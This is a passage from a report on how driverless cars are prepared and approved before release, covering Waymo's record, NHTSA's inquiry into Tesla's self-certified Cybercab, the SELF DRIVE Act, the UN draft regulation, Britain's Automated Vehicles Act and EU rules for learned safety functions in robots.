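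Waymo therefore seems to have achieved most of the reduction before it had much driverless experience, which supports crediting the work it did before release. This evidence is limited because the early figure comes from few crashes, Waymo has since changed how it calculates the benchmark, and expansion into new cities may have hidden some improvement.

Before release, Waymo also drove 20 million test miles, most of them with an operator ready to take over. This driving gave its engineers training data and revealed failures they had not expected. Waymo's crash record therefore supports careful preparation as a whole, but researchers cannot tell from it how much of the benefit came from hazard analysis and how much from supervised driving. To separate the two, they would need to compare Waymo with a company that had similar experience but skipped the analysis, and no such company has published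 its mileage.

### Where the two views conflict

Failure-mode analysis and learning from deployment are compatible over most of a car's development. Driving reveals failures that analysts missed, and analysts can use each one to guard against other failures with different causes. Preparation also protects a company's chance to keep learning from driving. Cruise lost its driverless permits after one badly handled crash, and General Motors later shut Cruise down.

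Once a company has good evidence that its cars are safer than human drivers, delaying their deployment is likely to lead to more injuries. Waymo estimates that its fleet prevents a serious-injury crash about every eight days. If Waymo delayed entering a city where its cars would drive 400,000 miles a week, then at its average rates, a four-week delay would lead to about five more injury crashes, with a one-in-three chance that one of them would be serious.

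Delaying an update usually does much less harm than delaying a first deployment, because the existing version can keep driving. If that version already prevents 82 percent of injury crashes and the new one would prevent 83 percent, the company forgoes only that one-point improvement while it tests for new faults. A long delay is harder to justify when the update repairs a dangerous defect, but the company can restrict the cars while it tests the repair.

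A real conflict arises when a car is safer on average but has a serious unfixed hazard. In the example above, suppose human drivers have 100 crashes a month in the area where the car would operate. Waiting a month for a complete repair would then mean 100 crashes instead of about 30, which would do more harm than releasing the car at once.

The company could do better if it can keep the car out of the rare situation and leave that driving to people. This would result in about 21 crashes in total, fewer than either waiting or releasing the car without restrictions. A robotaxi service, for example, might avoid streets near schools when buses are running. But the company must know about the hazard to impose such a restriction, and the car or its operators must be able to tell when it applies.

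## What the law requires before deployment

Waymo decides for itself when its software is ready, as US federal law allows. American carmakers certify their own vehicles, and the regulator intervenes if it later finds a problem. In Europe and Japan, an authority must examine evidence and approve a vehicle before the maker can sell it. Only the European and Japanese approach requires an outsider to check a company's safety analysis before release, and the check is useful only if the outsider can tell a good analysis from a bad one.

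### Self-certification and the Cybercab

NHTSA writes the Federal Motor Vehicle Safety Standards, which cover matters such as brakes, lights and crash protection. A maker certifies that its vehicle meets every standard that applies, and can then sell it without showing NHTSA the evidence. If a vehicle turns out to violate a standard or have a defect that creates an unreasonable safety risk, the maker must recall it, and NHTSA can order a recall if the maker refuses. Tesla recalled Autopilot, and Waymo recalled its software for responding to school buses, after NHTSA opened investigations.

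No federal standard covers how well an automated driving system drives, so a maker can meet every federal standard without analysing how its driving software could fail.

The dispute over Tesla's Cybercab, a two-seat robotaxi without a steering wheel, pedals or mirrors, is about equipment. NOTUS's *Feds Open Probe Into Elon Musk's Autonomous Taxis* (2026) reports that Tesla sent dozens of Cybercabs onto Austin streets on 3 September 2026. NHTSA opened an inquiry the same day, covering an estimated 1,000 cars. Tesla had told the agency that the car met all applicable standards. According to NHTSA's *Tesla Cybercab FMVSS Certification* (2026), the agency wants to know what process and data Tesla relied on, and how much Tesla's claim depended on deciding that some standards did not apply.

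A week later, NHTSA issued a Special Order, a legal demand for answers under oath. It contains 21 requests, and the penalty for failing to answer fully and truthfully is up to $139 million (Lambert, 2026, *NHTSA orders Tesla to prove its Cybercab is legal to sell*). One request concerns the brake standard, which requires that service brakes "be activated by means of a foot control" (quoted in Rivers, 2026, *Tesla Swears Cybercab Meets Federal Safety Standards*). Others cover mirrors, turn signals that cancel when the steering wheel turns back, and whether Tesla fitted temporary controls to certify the car. If it did, removing them could break a separate rule against disabling required safety equipment.

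Tesla says the Cybercab is exempt from the rules on manual controls, as DaSilva (2026) reports in *Tesla Officially Launches Cybercab And Is Immediately Hit With NHTSA Safety Probe*. Lambert expects Tesla to argue that rules written for human drivers were never meant for a car that does all the driving. Tesla's reasoning is not public. The company asked for eight more weeks to reply, and NHTSA gave it until 30 October. In the published version of its answer, Tesla says only, in one sentence, that the whole file is confidential. Meanwhile, Tesla's engineering chief said the company aimed to start selling the car to the public by the end of the year, according to Claims Journal's *Tesla Aiming Sell Cybercab Robotaxis by End of Year Despite Federal Probe* (2026).

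In June 2026, NHTSA proposed dropping the brake pedal requirement for driverless vehicles, largely agreeing that a missing pedal may do no harm in a car that nobody drives. Xinhua's *U.S. regulator opens probe into Tesla Cybercab self-certification* (2026) reports that the pedal rule is one of several NHTSA is rewriting, and that the existing standards stay in force until it finishes.

Tesla could have asked NHTSA for an exemption, which lets a maker sell up to 2,500 non-compliant vehicles a year for two years. A maker can qualify by, for example, persuading NHTSA that the vehicles are at least as safe as the standard requires. Zoox, Amazon's robotaxi company, applied for an exemption, and Stan (2026) reports in *Tesla self-certified the Cybercab. NHTSA is now investigating* that NHTSA approved it in July. Ann Carlson, a former acting head of NHTSA quoted in Techdirt's *Musk's Robotaxis Under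 Investigation For Dodging Safety Standards* (2026), called Tesla's decision not to apply "gobsmacking". An exemption is the closest thing in US car law to advance approval, and companies will have little reason to apply for one if NHTSA lets Tesla's certification stand.

NHTSA's decision about the pedals will provide little evidence of whether Tesla worked out how the driving software could fail. The agency usually takes up that question later, as a suspected defect. On 23 September it received a petition alleging that Tesla's robotaxis exceed the speed limit in active school zones, with links to three videos. NHTSA's *Exceeds posted speed limits in active school zones* (2026) records no crashes or injuries. The agency opened the petition on 9 October and must first decide whether to grant it. The allegation may be wrong, but Tesla could have tested for this failure in simulation before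 the cars drove near any school. No federal rule required it to show anyone that it had done so.

### The recommendation after Tempe

The NTSB can recommend rules but cannot make them. After the Tempe crash, NTSB (2019) recommended that NHTSA require every company testing an automated driving system on public roads to submit a safety self-assessment (H-19-47). It also recommended that NHTSA continually evaluate these reports and determine whether each plan had appropriate safeguards, including adequate monitoring of the operator's attention (H-19-48).

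NHTSA (2020) declined the recommendations in a letter of 6 March. It wrote that it knew of no consensus among developers on how to evaluate such information "from a safety perspective", and that voluntary disclosure was the best and quickest way to promote transparency and safety. Its guidance already encouraged companies to publish self-assessments covering 12 topics, such as the operational design domain, safe fallback and the car's behaviour after a crash. NHTSA promised to reconsider the recommendations once there was more agreement.

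The agency had a point about driving software, since even the standards written since then let makers decide how many missed pedestrians are acceptable. But checking for much of what went wrong at Uber required no consensus on driving software. A reviewer could have asked for the safety plan, which did not exist, and asked how many operator recordings supervisors had checked.

The NTSB also asked Arizona to require each company to submit an application with a plan for managing crashes and inattentive operators, and to have experts evaluate it before granting a permit. It asked the association of state motor-vehicle officials to encourage other states to do the same. Test cars would then need approval in advance. Vehicle-approval laws elsewhere do not usually cover test cars, because they apply to vehicles that a maker intends to sell.

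NHTSA is working on rules for how driverless cars behave. Claims Journal's *US Takes Aim at Autonomous Car Mishaps in Safety Rulemaking Push* (2026) reports that the agency plans to consult on "behavioral competencies" and tests to measure them, and hopes to finish before the president's term ends in January 2029. NHTSA's administrator, Jonathan Morrison, wants standards objective enough for a maker to "know with certainty" whether its vehicle complies. Such standards suit self-certification, but a maker can prepare its software for a fixed set of tests. Those tests might well omit combinations of events like those that led to the failures in Tempe and San Francisco.

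### Bills in Congress and permits from states

The main federal proposal is the SELF DRIVE Act. The version introduced in February 2026, reproduced in Bill Sponsor's *SELF DRIVE Act of 2026* (2026), would forbid anyone to sell an automated driving system without a safety case. The safety case would have to include the maker's hazard analyses, its criteria for acceptable performance, and an explanation of how the car detects the limits of its domain, responds to school buses and reaches a minimal risk condition. NHTSA would have until 30 September 2027 to turn this into a safety standard, which would require a separate safety case for every version of the software.

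The bill would require companies to do the analysis, but nobody would have to check it before release. A manufacturer would certify that its safety case was complete and give it to NHTSA on request. AlgeriaTech's *A Decade of Failed Attempts Ends With H.R.7390* reports that OOIDA, an association of American truck drivers, objected by comparing the plan with the electronic devices that log drivers' hours, which manufacturers also certify themselves and some of which proved vulnerable to cyberattack. Still, manufacturers would have a reason to write a safety case if they had to produce it on demand, and investigators could compare it with what happened in a crash.

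Under the bill, states could no longer ban the sale of a vehicle that had a safety case. The Center for Auto Safety, a consumer group, objected in testimony (Brooks, 2026), expressing "grave concerns" about what it considered a broad and unnecessary assertion of federal authority. A House subcommittee nevertheless advanced the bill in February by 12 votes to 11, largely on party lines.

In June, Peters, Fischer and Little (2026) of the law firm Holland & Knight reported that a House committee had backed a federal framework for driverless lorries, with strong support from both parties, as part of a separate, wider highway bill. They noted that it was unclear whether the House would agree on rules for other automated vehicles. In July, the committee's chairman said that the bill would not reach the House floor until after the August recess, according to *Graves* (Ogozalek, 2026).

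Until Congress acts, any check before release comes from the states, which control who may operate on their roads. California issues separate permits for testing with a driver, testing without one and serving the public, and it stopped Cruise by suspending its permits. Texas, where the Cybercab runs, has required authorisation for driverless commercial services since May 2026. It relies mainly on the company's own statement that its vehicles can obey traffic law and reach a minimal risk condition. *Autonomous truck deployment prompts pushback as states write rules* (Chenoweth, 2026) describes other states drafting rules for driverless lorries amid public wariness and lawsuits.

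### The UN regulation

Most countries outside North America approve vehicles before sale, and many do so under United Nations regulations. Under a 1958 agreement, countries that apply the same UN regulation accept each other's approvals under it, so a manufacturer needs only one approval per regulation. The United States is not a party to the agreement.

UN experts finished a draft regulation for automated driving systems in January 2026 and sent it for a vote that June. Because such regulations take effect about six months after adoption, no car could hold an approval under it before 2027. The draft requires a car to be free of unreasonable risk, and a maker would go through these steps:

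1. Auditors examine the maker's safety management system, meaning how it finds hazards, controls changes and learns from incidents.
2. The maker submits a safety case for the driving system, and assessors examine its arguments and evidence.
3. The authority tests the car on a track and on public roads, and checks whether the maker's simulations are realistic enough to count as evidence.
4. If the authority grants approval, the maker monitors its cars in use and reports safety-relevant events, and the authority can withdraw approval.

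Each step makes up for a weakness in another. Tests may reveal that a control described in the safety case does not work, and reports from actual use may reveal failures too rare to appear in tests.

Rules with a similar structure already exist for narrower uses. Since 2021, UN Regulation 157 has allowed countries to approve systems that drive on motorways without constant supervision, originally at up to 60 km/h and now at up to 130 km/h. A 2022 European Union regulation covers fully automated vehicles, initially limited to 1,500 of each type a year.

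The UN experts also drafted a parallel text for countries that use self-certification, including the United States. Its technical requirements are similar, but a country that adopts it can let manufacturers certify their own compliance. Adopting the text would therefore not by itself introduce advance approval in the United States.

### Britain's Automated Vehicles Act

Parliament passed the Automated Vehicles Act in May 2024. The government must authorise a car before it can legally drive itself in Britain, and must first decide that the car can travel safely and legally without anyone monitoring it. The Act bases its safety standard on "careful and competent human drivers", a stricter comparison than the average driver used in Waymo's published figures.

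The Act leaves most details about evidence to regulations. The Law Commissions, the official bodies whose 2022 report the Act largely follows, recommended that applicants submit a safety case for the authority to assess alongside test results. A company has to take responsibility for each authorised car, and a service with nobody in charge inside the vehicle also needs a licensed operator. The company and the operator will both have to supply information once the cars are in use.

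The Act makes it a crime to give the authorities false or misleading safety information, or to withhold safety information they are entitled to require. The offence is more serious if somebody then dies or is seriously injured. Staff who met regulators after a crash like Cruise's would risk prosecution if they left out a fact that the law required them to disclose. The Act also provides for inspectors who, much like the NTSB, investigate incidents to learn from them and not to assign blame.

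The government plans to have the full system in force in the second half of 2027. It also planned a permit scheme from spring 2026 so that companies could start small pilot passenger services before the main approval process exists.

| System | Who judges safety before release | Evidence the maker has to produce | Status in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| US self-certification | The maker | Its own basis for certifying the vehicle's equipment and performance, if NHTSA asks | In force |
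| SELF DRIVE Act | The maker | A safety case, if NHTSA asks | Bill, with no final vote |
| UN regulation on automated driving systems | An approval authority | Safety case, audit, tests and reports from use | Not yet applicable |
| Automated Vehicles Act | The British government | Evidence set by regulations, then information from use | Law passed; full system planned for late 2027 |

### Robots and learned safety functions in the European Union

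The European Union's AI Act (2024) regulates high-risk AI systems. Cars and aircraft fall under their own approval laws, but the Act can cover a robot if a learned component performs a safety function that product law requires an independent body to assess. The table applies the Act's main duties to a learned detector that slows a robot arm when somebody comes near.

| Duty | What the maker has to do | Example |
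|---|---|---|
| Risk management | Identify foreseeable risks, including from foreseeable misuse, reduce them, and test against measures set in advance | List the ways the detector can miss a person, such as someone crouching behind a pallet |
| Accuracy and robustness | Make the system withstand errors and faults, for instance with a backup | Stop the arm if the camera freezes |
| Human oversight | Let people understand the system's limits, avoid trusting it too much, and stop it | Show the worker which areas the detector cannot see, and put a stop button within reach |
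| Conformity assessment | Show before sale that the system meets the requirements | Have an independent body examine the detector |

The Act's human oversight duty covers automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on a machine's output, which was the problem Tesla's drivers had. But the Act does not set a minimum time for a person to react. A maker could provide a clear display and a stop button and still depend on a worker noticing a fault within half a second, unless it found during risk management that nobody can notice one that quickly.

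For most of the uses that the Act lists separately, such as recruitment, the maker carries out the conformity assessment itself, but some systems need an outside body's approval before deployment. A system that keeps learning can change without a new assessment if the maker described the changes in advance and included them in the first assessment. Any other substantial change requires a new assessment.

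The original timetable applied these duties to the listed uses from August 2026 and to AI in products from August 2027. In November 2025, the European Commission proposed a delay, partly because the technical standards for makers were late. In May 2026, negotiators for the European Parliament and the member states provisionally agreed to move the start dates to 2 December 2027 for the listed uses and 2 August 2028 for products. They also discussed letting robot makers meet the requirements through machinery law instead of directly under the Act. Under either timetable, the duties for AI in robots did not yet apply in late 2026.

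The Machinery Regulation (2023/1230) applies earlier, from 20 January 2027. It covers safety functions with "fully or partially self-evolving behaviour" based on machine learning. An independent body must assess these functions, even if the maker follows every relevant standard. The maker's risk assessment must include hazards that could foreseeably arise as the behaviour evolves after sale. The control system must keep the machine within its defined task and space, and people must be able to correct the machine at any time. The system must also record data on its safety-related decisions, which the maker keeps for a year.

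The Regulation does not define "self-evolving", so a manufacturer may argue that a network trained in the factory and then frozen does not evolve. Such a network can be just as hard to predict as one that keeps learning.

The rule also covers only functions that ensure safety. If a learned policy moves the arm but a conventional controller limits its speed and force, the maker can argue that the controller alone performs the safety function and avoid the independent assessment. This gives makers a commercial reason to build the separate limits that engineers already recommend. But if a maker relies on this argument, outsiders might never examine hazards that speed and force limits cannot prevent, such as mixing dangerous chemicals.

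### Objections to approval in advance

Approval takes time, and driving software changes often. If a company released a new version every eight weeks and an authority took twelve weeks to examine each one, the authority would fall further behind with every release. Authorities therefore usually approve the company's process for controlling changes and re-examine only significant changes, but someone then has to decide which changes are significant. The software change behind Waymo's school-bus failures might have looked like routine maintenance. A better test of significance would be whether the changed part feeds into a decision that could seriously hurt someone, however small the change.

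Because delay can cause injuries, there is a good case for staged permits like Britain's pilots, which let a company start while it gathers evidence. The case for having no check at all is weaker, because a company cannot know its car is safer until it has the evidence an authority would ask for.

Companies may produce documents that satisfy an assessor without making the product safer. The strongest example is the 737 MAX, which the FAA approved based on Boeing's flawed assessment. Tests can also miss problems. Volkswagen's diesel cars passed official emissions tests for years because their software detected the test and reduced emissions only then. A driving system could likewise perform well on a published set of manoeuvres and badly elsewhere.

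Defenders of approval can reply that these failures call for better examinations. An assessor could choose some tests without warning the company, inject faults, and ask the company which of its assumptions about people it has tested. This requires engineers who understand the technology at least as well as the company's own, and an authority without them will tend to rely on what the company tells it. NHTSA's 2020 objection is still partly valid, because nobody has yet shown that assessors can reliably identify weak safety cases.

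Assessment costs favor large firms. If an assessment costs $5 million, it adds $10,000 to the cost of each vehicle for a company that builds 500, but only $100 for one that builds 50,000. Large companies can also afford to wait. The AI Act slightly reduces the burden on small firms through simpler documents and lower fees, and mutual recognition under the UN agreement saves makers from repeating the process in each country.

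Self-certification favours large firms in a different way, because they can better survive the consequences of a mistake. Few start-ups could pay damages like those in the Florida verdict against Tesla. It also favours firms willing to take legal risks. Zoox waited for an exemption, while Tesla certified its own car and began carrying passengers within weeks of Zoox's approval.

### Evidence on outcomes

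No published study appears to compare the safety of driverless cars under the two approaches. Most driverless mileage outside China comes from the United States, and the British and UN systems are too new to have added any. Waymo built its good record under self-certification and state permits, which suggests that a company can be careful without a federal examiner. But Uber and Cruise operated under the same federal law, and it did not prevent their carelessness.

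Differences in national road death rates probably depend far more on how far people drive, how fast, and how often after drinking than on how cars are approved. The United States and Canada both let makers certify their own vehicles, yet about 12 people in every 100,000 die on the roads each year in the United States, compared with about 5 in Canada. The rate is between 4 and 5 in the European Union, where authorities approve cars before sale.

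Approval rules can change a system's design. Tesla's European cars, for example, had to warn drivers sooner than its American ones. To find out whether such differences prevent injuries, researchers would need crash and mileage data for similar systems under both sets of rules. The SELF DRIVE Act would provide some of that data by requiring companies to report crashes and, for at least five years, their quarterly mileage.
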